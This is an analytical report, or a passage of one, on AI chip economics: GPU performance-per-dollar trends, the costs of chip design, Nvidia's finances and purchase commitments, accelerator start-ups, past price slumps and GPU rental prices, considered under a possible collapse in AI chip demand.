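The end of 2016 is the most natural cut-off, because Nvidia began adding 16-bit hardware to its GPUs that year, starting with the P100, and added matrix units in 2017. In Bergal's data, the price of 16-bit multiply-add operations, the kind that matrix units perform, fell 40% a year between 2015 and early 2020, so a dollar bought 67% more each year. She thought this might be a one-off catch-up as designers gave more of the chip to 16-bit arithmetic. Stopping in 2016 also avoids the 2017 rise in card prices, which Bergal believed cryptocurrency miners caused.

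Her figures for March 2011 to December 2016 fit that cut-off. They imply a tenfold gain in 16 years, or 15.5% a year. Epoch AI's fit runs five years past the cut-off, but it counts only 32-bit operations, which leaves out most of what Nvidia added for AI. Including the later years also seems to have changed the estimate little. A study that Epoch AI cites found that GPU speed doubled every 2.4 years between 2006 and 2017, while Epoch AI's estimate up to 2021 was 2.31 years, with an interval of 2.14 to 2.51.

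A baseline of 33% a year is therefore reasonable. It is based on far more cards than Bergal's estimate and covers the whole market, but the true rate for the best-value cards may have been closer to half that.

### Five years at each rate

At 49% a year, the rate for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar would rise 7.3-fold in five years. The last column divides that by the gain at each older rate:

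| Older rate | Growth per year | Gain in five years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, 2006–2021 | 33% | 4.1 times | 1.8 times |
| Best value in each month, 2006–2021 | 26% | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| Cheapest cards in shops, 2011–2016 | 15.5% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times |

At the 33% baseline rate, a dollar would buy a little over half as much computing after five years as it would on the AI trend. The 7.3-fold gain would take about seven years instead of five.

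The size of the gap is very uncertain. If the AI rate is at the bottom of its interval and the older rate is at the top of its own, both are 36% and there is no gap. At the opposite extremes, with the AI rate at 66% and the older rate at 29%, the gap is 3.5 times.

The comparison is meant for a scenario in which all AI chip purchases collapse. The older rate would probably be too pessimistic if companies stopped only frontier training.

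### Why the two rates are not like for like

The older studies count ordinary 32-bit operations, while the 49% series uses bit-weighted peak rates. To see how much this matters, compare the P100 of 2016 with the H100 at its 2023 price:

1. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 gives 37 times as much bit-weighted performance per dollar as the P100. On the scale where the GB300 scores 2.33, the H100 scored 0.80 in early 2023. The H100 was therefore 37 × 0.80 ÷ 2.33 = 12.7 times as good as the P100, a gain of 44% a year over seven years.
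2. The P100 has no matrix units, so its score is the same in both formats: 16 × 21.3 and 32 × 10.6 both come to about 340.
3. The H100 scores 16 × 990 = 15,840 on its matrix units but only 32 × 67 = 2,144 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is 7.4 times less.
4. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 was therefore only 12.7 ÷ 7.4 = 1.7 times as good per dollar as the P100, a gain of 8% a year.

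Measured the same way as the old 33% baseline, these two AI chips improved at a rate of 8%, about a quarter as fast. Nvidia had used much of the chip for matrix units, and AI customers were willing to pay far more per chip. The 8% figure shows that the gap between 33% and 49% depends heavily on what one counts. It doesn't predict what gamers would get, because a gamer would have had little reason to buy an H100.

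The number format can change the rate even among chips that all have matrix units. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) fits two trends to data-centre GPUs. At a fixed 16-bit format, the price per operation falls 30% a year, so a dollar buys 43% more operations each year. If each chip uses the shortest format it supports, the price falls 41% a year and a dollar buys 69% more. This 26-point gap is larger than the 16-point gap between the old baseline and the AI trend.

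The two sources also treat prices differently. The 2022 study gives every model equal weight regardless of sales, while the 49% series weights chips by spending. The 49% series therefore also rises when buyers move to a better chip that is already on sale, as happened with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Studies that use release prices find slower growth for AI chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* puts it at 31% a year for 32-bit arithmetic and 41% for 16-bit from 2007 to 2025, including matrix units once they existed. An Epoch AI series that prices each GPU at one-eighth of an eight-GPU server gives about 30% a year. These trends are close to the old baseline, although they cover some of the same early years. A factor of 1.8 is therefore a rough guide to what AI demand adds, and the true figure could be close to 1.

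### The easier gains of the early years

The old rate may be too high an estimate of future growth because GPUs before 2017 had sources of growth that are now largely used up. Sun and colleagues compared 1,929 GPUs and named higher clock speed as the most important cause of better performance. Clock speed tripled, from about 600 megahertz to 1.8 gigahertz. Power use in the largest cards also doubled, from about 150 to 300 watts, then levelled off because air and water cooling could not remove much more heat.

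If clock speed tripled over 13 years, it contributed about 9% a year. Taking that out of the 33% leaves about 22% a year (1.33 ÷ 1.09). *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reaches a similar figure differently, starting from 26% a year and arguing that 20% is more realistic without the rapid progress before 2008. It also notes that since about the 28 nm node, the cost per logic gate has fallen more slowly than Moore's law would suggest.

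If performance per dollar grew 20% to 22% a year, it would rise 2.5 to 2.7 times in five years, and the gap with the AI trend would widen to 2.7 to 3 times. However, the slowdown does not yet appear in the 32-bit data. In its 2023 report, Epoch AI described the growth in speed as regular over nearly two decades.

AI chips use the same transistors, and their clock speeds have hardly changed since 2010, but designers have gained performance by letting the chips use more power. Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU used 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025. Data centres can install cooling for such chips, but a home PC card has to work with an ordinary power supply and fans, so demand from gamers would support less progress of this kind.

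### What games do with matrix units

Games now use the matrix units that Nvidia first built for AI. With Nvidia's DLSS software, the card draws each image at a lower resolution, and a small neural network running on those units fills in the missing detail. A card that draws at 1,920 by 1,080 for a 3,840 by 2,160 screen calculates only a quarter of the screen's pixels in the usual way. The newest version also generates whole frames between those the card draws. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*, Borderlands 4, Battlefield 6 and ARC Raiders came out in 2025 with support for it.

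Gamers therefore also create demand for matrix units and short number formats, so Nvidia would have a reason to keep improving them if AI demand collapsed. A 32-bit baseline also misses part of what gamers get for their money today. If upscaling lets a card show twice as many frames, the player benefits even though the card's 32-bit rate is unchanged.

The support is narrow. The upscaling network has to run on one card within the few milliseconds between frames, so gamers have no use for links between 72 GPUs or for number formats that keep a long training run stable. Games with upscaling are evidence that developers use the hardware cards already have, but not that players would pay for matrix units twice as fast.

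### What the gaming market pays for now

Recent gaming cards show little sign that AI spending has made ordinary arithmetic cheaper. The best release price in Bergal's data, from 2017, was about $0.03 per billion 32-bit operations per second, or 33 billion per second per dollar. The best value in Epoch AI's 2023 data was AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, from late 2022, at 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar over two years of use, or 67 billion per second per dollar. The best value doubled in about five and a half years, a gain of 13% a year. Because the $0.03 is rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 10% to 17%, a range that includes Bergal's 15.5% for the years before 2017.

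The gaming market is still large, though small beside AI. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia's gaming revenue was $4.27 billion (Jacobs, *Nvidia's $57 billion quarter shows the AI boom isn't slowing down*), or 7.5% of the company's sales. NVIDIA (2025) reported a gross margin of 73% and operating expenses of $5.8 billion for the same quarter. At that margin, gaming would have brought in $3.1 billion after production costs, enough to cover about half of those expenses, but its actual margin may well be lower.

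A year later, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Gaming and all other businesses brought in the remaining $8.2 billion.

Current sales may understate what gamers would spend, because AI demand restricts the supply of gaming cards. In February 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expected supply to stay very tight for several quarters, according to gram.pl's *Nvidia porzuca graczy*. The article attributes this to the memory shortage and demand for AI chips. MegaObzor's *NVIDIA передумала выпускать Super-видеокарты* cites a report in The Information that Nvidia had postponed an update to its current gaming cards and that the next generation, planned for production in late 2027, could slip to 2028 or later.

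If AI companies stopped buying, memory for gaming cards would become cheaper and Nvidia would have good reason to launch new cards sooner. Gaming cards might then improve faster than their old rate for a few years, as they adopted designs and manufacturing processes that AI customers had already paid for.

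## Who pays for new chip designs

Once gaming cards had caught up with the designs AI customers paid for, someone would have to pay for new designs. A chip company pays most of a design's cost before it sells any chips, and that cost is the same whether it sells a thousand or a million.

### What a design costs before the first sale

A leading accelerator has five main fixed costs:

- Engineers' time. Dally's estimate of 3,000 person-years per GPU comes to $1.2 billion at an assumed $400,000 per person per year. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, he said that the arithmetic is the easy part. He once built a chip for analysing genetic data with a student, and its central circuit could have been written in an afternoon. The memory system and the network around such a circuit take most of the work.
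- Design software, which places and connects billions of transistors. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* quotes a product planner at the chip company Achronix who says that updated tools typically cost 25% more with each generation.
- Verification, which means simulating the design to find errors before manufacture. Engineers also have to test the first samples.
- Masks. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* estimated in 2022 that a full set cost over $1 million at 28 nm and over $10 million at 7 nm, and would approach $40 million at 3 nm.
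- Software for the finished chip, such as compilers and libraries.

Design mistakes make a new chip more expensive. A tape-out, which sends the finished design to the factory, costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months, according to a Reuters report cited in Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*. If the chip doesn't work, the company has to correct the design and pay for at least some new masks. Intel needed six revisions of its Ice Lake server processor, which first ran in December 2018 and went on sale in April 2021. SemiAnalysis says Nvidia often gets from first sample to product in less than a year because it simulates its designs thoroughly.

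### Why the published estimates disagree

The best-known estimates of design cost come from the consulting firm International Business Strategies (IBS). The last column combines figures from Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond* with the 2 nm figure reported by Shilov, in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*:

| Process node | IBS, 2014 | IBS, 2018 | Other IBS estimates |
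|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | about $85 million | $51 million | – |
| 16/14 nm | about $310 million | $106 million | – |
| 7 nm | – | – | $222 million |
| 5 nm | – | $542 million | $436 million |
| 3 nm | – | – | $650 million |
| 2 nm | – | – | $725 million |

Between 2014 and 2018, IBS cut its estimate of the cost of designing a chip by 40% for 28 nm and by 66% for 16/14 nm. Either the first estimates were too high or designing for a process becomes much cheaper as engineers get used to it. Semiconductor Engineering calculates that a similar reduction would lower the design cost of a 5 nm chip to about $280 million.

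IBS also assumes that the company has nothing to reuse. Of the $725 million for a 2 nm chip, $314 million is for software and $154 million for verification. Shilov points out that large companies already own much of the circuitry and code they need, while start-ups license what they can and design only the parts that make their chip different. SemiAnalysis worked with start-ups that made 7 nm chips for $50 million to $75 million in total, at most a third of the IBS figure for 7 nm.

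Innovium, which made chips for network switches, had raised $402 million and still had $145 million when Marvell bought it in 2021. It had spent the other $257 million, along with its income from sales, on several generations of chips, the third at 7 nm.

The IBS figures may still be about right for the most ambitious designs. TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's first chip could have cost over $500 million to design. Dally's figure of 3,000 person-years implies an even higher cost for an Nvidia GPU.

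AI tools could lower these costs. Nvidia has to redraw a library of 2,500 to 3,000 small standard circuits each time it moves to a new process. Dally said this used to take eight people about ten months and now takes one GPU a night, according to PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised*. But that saves less than seven person-years, or about 0.2% of the work he estimates is needed to design a whole GPU. He also said AI was still a long way from designing a chip by itself (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*).

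OpenAI (2026) announced in June that its inference chip, Jalapeño, went from initial design to tape-out in nine months with help from OpenAI's own models. A custom chip usually takes 18 months to two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. The article notes that OpenAI's partner, Broadcom, also reuses much of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next. The nine months may leave out earlier work, since Reuters reported in early 2025 that OpenAI was already finishing its first design.

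### How many chips pay for a design

A company recovers its fixed costs when

units sold = fixed cost ÷ (price − unit cost)

By the cost estimate in the packaging section, an H100 costs about $12,300 to make, and Epoch AI put its 2025 price at $26,000. Each sale therefore leaves $13,700 to pay for the design. The other margins in the table are illustrative:

| Design | Fixed cost | Price − unit cost | Units to break even |
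|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up's 7 nm chip | $75 million | $10,000 | 7,500 |
| Technology company's first chip | $500 million | $10,000 | 50,000 |
| Data-centre GPU | $1.2 billion | $13,700 | 88,000 |
| Gaming GPU | $1.2 billion | $300 | 4 million |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million accelerators in 2026. At that rate, it would make 88,000 in less than a week. Scientific laboratories would have to build more than two supercomputers the size of Frontier to buy 88,000, and they would have to pay the same prices as AI companies. A company that designs a chip for its own use has no selling price, so the relevant price is that of the chips it would otherwise buy.

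When fewer chips are sold, each one costs more because the design cost is spread over fewer chips. In a model cited in eeNews Europe's *5nm wafer costs double says AI chip report*, a 5 nm chip costs $238 to manufacture, $108 to design and $80 to package and test, or $426 in total. The $108 equals the 2018 IBS estimate divided among 5 million chips. With a tenth of the sales, the design would cost $1,080 per chip and the total would more than triple, to about $1,400.

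### A release every year, a new design every two

Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs used to come out one to three years apart. In 2024 the company's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said it had moved to yearly releases. AMD and Huawei have also announced yearly schedules.

Not every release is a new design:

| Year | Nvidia release | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | H100 | New design |
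| 2024 | H200 | Same processor with faster memory |
| 2024 | B200 | New design with two dies |
| 2025 | B300 | Same generation, 1.5 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic, with fewer 64-bit circuits |
| 2026 | Rubin | New design with HBM4 |
| 2027, planned | Rubin Ultra | Same generation with more dies and more memory stacks |

The updates between generations reuse most of the circuits, so they cost far less than a new design. They mainly let Nvidia correct imbalances, such as Blackwell's slow computation of exponentials, and adopt better memory as soon as it is available.

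A design takes longer than the gap between releases, so teams have to overlap. If each design takes four years and a new one comes out every two, two teams are always at work. The average number of engineers depends only on the gap:

engineers employed = person-years per design ÷ years between designs

If each design takes 3,000 person-years, a new design every two years needs 1,500 engineers, and one every year would need 3,000. Overlapping teams are also risky because the second team must make many decisions before customers have used the first team's chip.

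Nvidia's schedule has sometimes slipped. It had to change one of Blackwell's masks in 2024 because too few chips worked, which delayed volume production. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia said in July that its roadmap was intact, but didn't address rumours that its next rack, Kyber, had slipped from 2027 to 2028. Rubin arrived in 2026 and brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production, according to Tom's Hardware.

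### Could Nvidia pay without data centres?

NVIDIA forecast operating expenses of $9.2 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. These cover research, development, sales and administration but not the cost of making chips. Research and development made up 84% of them in the previous quarter. Revenue outside data centres was $8.2 billion. At the company-wide gross margin of 74.8%, that leaves $6.1 billion after production costs, enough to cover two thirds of the forecast operating expenses.

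The true figure is probably lower, because gaming cards likely have a lower margin than AI chips. Some of the $8.2 billion may also depend on AI, since it includes computers and robots that run neural networks.

However, Nvidia has only recently begun to spend this much. The table compares the same $6.1 billion with its operating expenses in other quarters:

| Quarter ending | Operating expenses | Share that $6.1 billion would cover |
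|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $4.3 billion | 143% |
| October 2025 | $5.8 billion | 105% |
| July 2026 | $8.4 billion | 73% |
| October 2026 (forecast) | $9.2 billion | 67% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | about $11 billion | 56% |

Without data-centre revenue, Nvidia would have to cut its spending to roughly its late-2025 level to break even. That budget could still support a new generation of accelerators, since Nvidia was already developing Rubin at the time. The spending forecast for the January quarter is unusually high because the quarter has an extra week and includes transition costs, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*.

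One way to make the cut is to release new designs less often. If Nvidia released one every three years instead of every two, and all its operating expenses fell in proportion, they would drop by a third to $6.1 billion. Assuming a proportional drop is optimistic, since the company would still have to maintain its software and sell its products.

At 49% growth a year, performance per dollar rises 2.2-fold (1.49²) over a two-year chip generation. If each generation brought the same gain but took three years, growth would fall to 30% a year, and performance per dollar would rise 3.8-fold over five years instead of 7.3-fold. The loss might be smaller, because each generation could use an extra year of progress in transistors and memory.

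Nvidia could also protect its research, which is its cheapest work. Dally's research group had more than 300 people in 2023, according to Merritt. At $400,000 each, 300 people would cost $120 million a year, compared with the company's current annual research and development budget of about $28 billion. That group developed the link between Blackwell's two dies. Nvidia could keep inventing number formats and circuits on a small budget, but turning them into finished products would still be expensive.

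Only an extreme fall in AI demand would force these cuts. If its gross margin stayed the same, Nvidia would need about $12.3 billion in quarterly revenue to cover $9.2 billion of operating expenses. Data centres would have to supply only $4.1 billion of that, so data-centre revenue could fall by 96% and Nvidia would still cover its expenses. Even if price cuts reduced the margin to 50%, data-centre revenue could fall by 90%. In the October quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its forecast operating expenses, according to Mint (2026).

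After a 90% fall in sales, a company that could still afford to design its next accelerator might well postpone it, because the remaining customers might buy too few to justify the cost.

Nvidia's purchase commitments are a more immediate danger than its design budget. Tom's Hardware reports that it has committed to buy $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity, including $203 billion in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028. Its revenue outside data centres would be only $33 billion a year at the October rate. Nvidia had $57 billion in cash and debt securities at the end of July, enough to cover a $3.1 billion quarterly shortfall for more than four years. That money would run out much sooner if suppliers enforced even a third of the commitments.

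Other companies can draw on businesses besides AI chips. AMD can spread some of its development costs over PC and server processors. Google built its first TPU after predicting in 2013 that it would need twice the data-centre capacity if each user spent three minutes a day on voice search. Its search business could pay for that chip without outside AI customers, though Google would have less reason to design new ones if it needed less AI computing.

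### When a specialised chip pays

Fewer AI buyers would also affect whether customers choose general or specialised chips. Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, describe a cycle in which better processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for further improvements. The cycle can also reverse. If some buyers leave, the rest must pay more of the fixed costs, so progress slows and more buyers leave. Gamers and scientists would face this problem if AI companies stopped sharing the cost of Nvidia's designs.

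Thompson and Spanuth modelled when it pays to replace a general processor with a specialised one, based on the design cost, the number of chips needed, the speedup and how fast general processors improve. For a market of about 83,000 processors, they found that a specialised chip had to be 100 times as fast to be worthwhile in 2000–2004, but only twice as fast in 2008–2013, according to The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* (2019).

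The requirement fell because general processors were improving more slowly, so a specialised chip kept its lead for longer:

years of lead = log(speedup) ÷ log(1 + rival's yearly growth)

If GPU performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, a rival chip that starts out twice as good loses its lead in 1.7 years, about as long as a custom chip takes to design. At 20% a year, the lead lasts 3.8 years. Specialised designs would therefore have more time to earn back their cost if Nvidia's GPUs improved more slowly. But a collapse in AI purchases would also shrink the market for these designs, and for chips that run only neural networks, the loss of customers would outweigh the extra time.

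Customers also have to adapt their software. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost at $11 per line of code, according to The Next Platform, so moving a million-line program would cost $11 million. A customer that has paid this has less reason to move back.

### Start-ups with different designs

Investors have paid for designs that an established company would have found hard to justify. Most of these designs try to reduce the time and energy spent on moving data:

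- The third version of Cerebras's wafer-sized chip has 44 gigabytes of fast memory spread among its cores. Kimi K3 at 4.5 bits per weight would need 36 such chips to hold all its weights.
- Groq's first chip had only 230 megabytes of on-chip memory for weights, so a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights needed more than 300 chips. Reading the weights takes very little time, so each user gets text quickly.
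- Etched designed a chip, Sohu, that runs only transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It gives up flexibility to fit more multipliers.
- Mythic stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to voltage × conductance, and currents on a shared wire add up, so the memory does the multiply-accumulate itself. Electrical noise limits the precision, and converting the results to digital numbers takes energy.
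- Lightmatter first used light to multiply matrices, which also requires conversions to and from electrical signals.

In his Singapore talk, Dally objected to chips built around a particular algorithm, saying that hardwiring one version of attention restricts what a chip can run and gains nothing in return. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses a form of attention that needs much less arithmetic than earlier ones. Dally works for a competitor, but the numbers partly support him. Instruction overhead is already down to about 11%, so a fixed-function chip has to get most of its advantage from extra multipliers or better data movement.

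The companies have had very different results:

| Company | Money and customers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | One customer brought in 87% of revenue in the first half of 2024 | Agreed in January 2026 to supply OpenAI, in a deal reportedly worth over $10 billion |
| Groq | Raised $750 million in September 2025 | Licensed its technology to Nvidia in December 2025 |
| Etched | Raised $120 million in 2024 | Announced Sohu in June 2024 |
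| Graphcore | Raised about $700 million, but had revenue of only $2.7 million in 2022 | SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million |
| Mythic | Ran out of money in 2022 | Raised $13 million in 2023 to start again |
| Lightmatter | Raised $400 million in October 2024 | Moved its main business to optical links |

Cerebras shows how much a start-up can depend on one buyer. Its 2024 filing for a stock-market listing reported revenue of $136 million in the first half of that year. About $118 million of that came from the Abu Dhabi company G42, which was also an investor. The OpenAI deal made Cerebras less dependent on G42, but tied it to another company that itself needs money from investors in AI.

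SemiAnalysis predicted in 2022 that AI start-ups would be among the first casualties of rising design costs. A large company can survive a failed tape-out, but a start-up may run out of money while it waits for corrected chips.

### Which ideas would survive

If investors stopped funding AI start-ups but companies kept buying chips for inference, chip start-ups with paying customers would have the best chance of surviving. Cerebras, Groq and Etched all aim at inference, so a halt to frontier training wouldn't remove their main market. They would still have to sell enough chips to pay for the next design, and Etched would also depend on customers continuing to use transformers.

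If all AI chip purchases collapsed, few of these companies could survive in their present form. Cerebras has sold machines to scientific laboratories, and Mythic could sell low-power chips for cameras, but these markets are small for companies with such high fixed costs. Lightmatter has a better alternative because ordinary data centres also need optical links, but that demand would probably not grow soon enough to replace its AI customers. Earlier companies had similar trouble. ClearSpeed, which made highly parallel chips for scientific computing, had to cut back within three years because it sold too few.

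One company can carry on a chip design that another started. Groq gave Nvidia a non-exclusive licence, and Groq's founder and several other employees moved to Nvidia, which now sells racks of Groq chips alongside its Rubin chips. Press reports put the deal at about $20 billion. Nvidia recorded a $2.9 billion payment to Groq in the quarter to July 2026. It listed the payment under financing, where companies usually put delayed payments for earlier deals, so this was probably an instalment.

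That price reflects what Nvidia expected to earn from AI inference. After a collapse in AI demand, an established chip company could buy similar technology for far less, but it would have little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars turning it into a new product. Patents and finished designs would remain, but the engineers who understood them would probably move to other work. Ideas with uses outside AI, such as Lightmatter's optical links, would be most likely to find another backer.

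## What a fall in demand would do to chip costs and prices

A chip company that lost most of its customers might postpone new designs, which would slow progress. But it might also cut prices, which would immediately give the remaining buyers more computing per dollar. The size of the possible cut depends on the gap between a chip's selling price and its manufacturing cost.

That gap can widen or narrow while the chip and its production cost stay the same. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $600,000 on the international market but reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China, where export controls make it scarce, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

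### How much a price cut could give buyers

Gross margin is the share of revenue that a company has left after paying for production. It links price to cost:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, so its products sold for about four times what they cost to make, on average. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia expects 71% to 72% in the next quarter because it is paying more for components and manufacturing while honouring prices it has already agreed, so buyers won't benefit from the lower margin. If prices stay the same, the forecast implies that production costs will rise by 11% to 15%. Nvidia plans to charge more in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028 and expects its margin to recover to 72% or 73%.

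The next table shows what would happen if Nvidia cut its price instead. It assumes a chip that costs $10,000 to make and converts each gain into years of growth at 49%, the recent trend for AI chips:

| Gross margin | Price | Performance per dollar | Equivalent years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $40,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | $25,000 | 1.6 times | 1.2 |
| 50% | $20,000 | 2 times | 1.7 |
| 25% | $13,300 | 3 times | 2.8 |
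| 0% | $10,000 | 4 times | 3.5 |

If Nvidia's gross margin fell from 75% to 25%, performance per dollar would triple without any improvement in the chip, but this could happen only once. The gross profit on each chip would also fall from $30,000 to $3,300, so Nvidia would have to sell nine times as many chips to pay for the same design work.

The tripling is uncertain because Nvidia's 74.8% margin is an average for the whole company. By the cost estimate in the packaging section, an H100 costs about $12,300 to make, so its margin at the 2025 price of $26,000 is 53%. Cutting that to 25% would raise performance per dollar by a factor of only 1.6. But Nvidia's costs include its suppliers' profits, which would also shrink in a slump. If suppliers cut their prices by 30%, the chip that costs $10,000 to make would cost $7,000. At a 25% margin it would sell for $9,300, and performance per dollar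 would rise by a factor of 4.3.

Google and Amazon already get their own chips at close to production cost, and Epoch AI prices them that way. If Nvidia's GB300 carries a 75% margin, pricing it at production cost would raise its score for performance per dollar from 2.33 to 9.3, well above Google's TPU v6e (5.88) and Amazon's Trainium2 (4.38). Nvidia could match the TPU by cutting its margin to about 37%. So the TPU's advantage in these figures may come entirely from Epoch AI pricing it at close to production cost.

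A price cut by Nvidia would therefore most help the companies that can't design their own chips. Nvidia's main chips accounted for about 80% of the spending that Epoch AI tracked in the last quarter of 2025. If those chips had cost a third as much and other prices had stayed the same, the average dollar would have bought 2.1 times as much performance, compared with three times if every chip had cost a third as much.

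### Graphics cards and memory in past slumps

Nvidia went through two smaller gluts when cryptocurrency miners, who used graphics cards to earn new coins, stopped buying. After coin prices fell in 2018, its gaming revenue in the quarter to January 2019 was 45% lower than a year earlier. Its gross margin fell from 60.4% to 54.7% in one quarter. If costs had stayed the same, that would mean prices had dropped 13%. The actual drop was smaller, because Nvidia's margin also fell when it wrote off memory and other parts it no longer needed.

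Retail prices fell much more in 2022. The GeForce RTX 3090 Ti went on sale in March at $1,999, and by September American shops were selling it for about $1,100. Miners were selling off used cards, and buyers knew that a new generation was coming. Nvidia's gross margin fell from 65.5% to 43.5% in the quarter to July, but a charge of $1.34 billion, mostly for unsold stock, explains about 20 of those 22 points, so lower prices on the chips it did sell explain much less of the fall.

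Nvidia did the same when it lost a market for AI chips. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for sales to China of the H20, a slower version of the H100. Nvidia's gross margin for that quarter was 61.0%, and would have been 71.3% without charges related to the H20. Nvidia might not have found other buyers even at a discount. According to Epoch AI, the H20 has about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, so Nvidia would have had to cut the price by about two thirds to match the H100 on that measure.

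Memory prices fall much further in a slump. A standard 8-gigabit DRAM chip cost about $8 on contract in September 2018 and about $3 in the summer of 2019. In the next slump, Micron's gross margin fell from 47% in the quarter ending June 2022 to −33% in the quarter ending March 2023, partly because of a large write-off.

The difference comes mainly from competition. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make nearly interchangeable chips in factories that are expensive to leave idle, so each has reason to keep producing and undercut the others. Nvidia had one close rival in graphics cards and could order fewer chips from TSMC. The market for AI accelerators now lies between these cases. Software ties many customers to Nvidia, but Google has begun to sell TPUs to outside buyers, and all the large cloud companies have their own chips. On the November earnings call, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would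 accept lower margins to defend its market share against such chips, and Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, avoided a direct answer.

The slumps also affected development differently in memory and graphics. SK hynix announced in October 2022 that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half, though it kept spending on HBM. Nvidia's research and development spending rose 19% in the fiscal year after the 2018 slump and 39% in the year of the 2022 slump. Gamers and data centres were still buying new designs, so Nvidia had a reason to keep developing them. A collapse in AI purchases would remove Nvidia's main customers, which the crypto slumps never did.

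### What rental prices show

Most users of AI chips rent them by the hour, and rents respond to demand faster than purchase prices do. H100 rents peaked near $8 an hour during the shortage of 2023 and 2024, according to Barchart's *Stop Looking at Earnings*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour by October 2025. The two figures are for different kinds of rental, so the true fall was probably smaller than they imply. Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs, found an even larger drop, 88%, between January 2024 and September 2025, according to Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*. Over about the same period, the H100's purchase price fell only about 13% by Epoch AI's estimates, so the companies renting out the chips bore most of the loss.

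Many analysts expected rents to keep falling as faster Blackwell chips arrived. Instead they rose. SemiAnalysis attributes this to growing use of open models and of AI agents, which run many steps for each request. Rising memory prices also made servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. Tunguz, a venture investor, reported that the B200's rent more than doubled in about six weeks in spring 2026. The cloud company Nebius raised its list prices in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The last two rows come from an index in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*:

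| Chip and kind of price | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| B200, spot | $2.31 (March 2026) | $4.95 (April 2026) | +114% |
| H100, Nebius list price | $3.85 (September 2026) | $4.50 (October 2026) | +17% |
| B300, index | $4.55 (late 2025) | $7.72 (October 2026) | +70% |
| B300, index | $7.72 (October 2026) | $7.19 (November 2026) | −7% |

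Even the A100, released in 2020, cost more to rent in autumn 2026 than in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. But Sarı (2026) found in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median listed rent for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the newest group's rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Some of that rise came from changes in which chips providers listed.

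The 7% fall in November is a small example of how lost demand affects rents. It came after the US government announced new limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and data centres in Asia began to look for American customers. Rents stayed 58% above their level of a year earlier because other customers wanted the chips. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a personal newsletter, relays a report that SpaceX cut its Blackwell rents by up to 35% later that month. If true, that cut would be much larger, but it was made by a single supplier.

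In a severe slump, rents could fall a long way before owners switched their chips off. Owners have already paid for the chips, so any rent above electricity and other running costs is better than none. If an H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the chip costs 14 cents an hour to power.

Rents this low would make new chips hard to sell. A chip that did an H100's work with half the electricity would save 7 cents an hour, or about $610 a year, so nobody with idle H100s would pay thousands of dollars for it. The chips that operators already own would compete with every new design until the old chips wore out or demand recovered.

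### Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments

Nvidia could respond to the earlier gluts partly by ordering less. It now has less freedom to do so because its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes the first increase mainly to memory, and Tom's Hardware gives the same reason for the second.

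| Fiscal year, ending in January | Commitments as of July 2026 | Commitments as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

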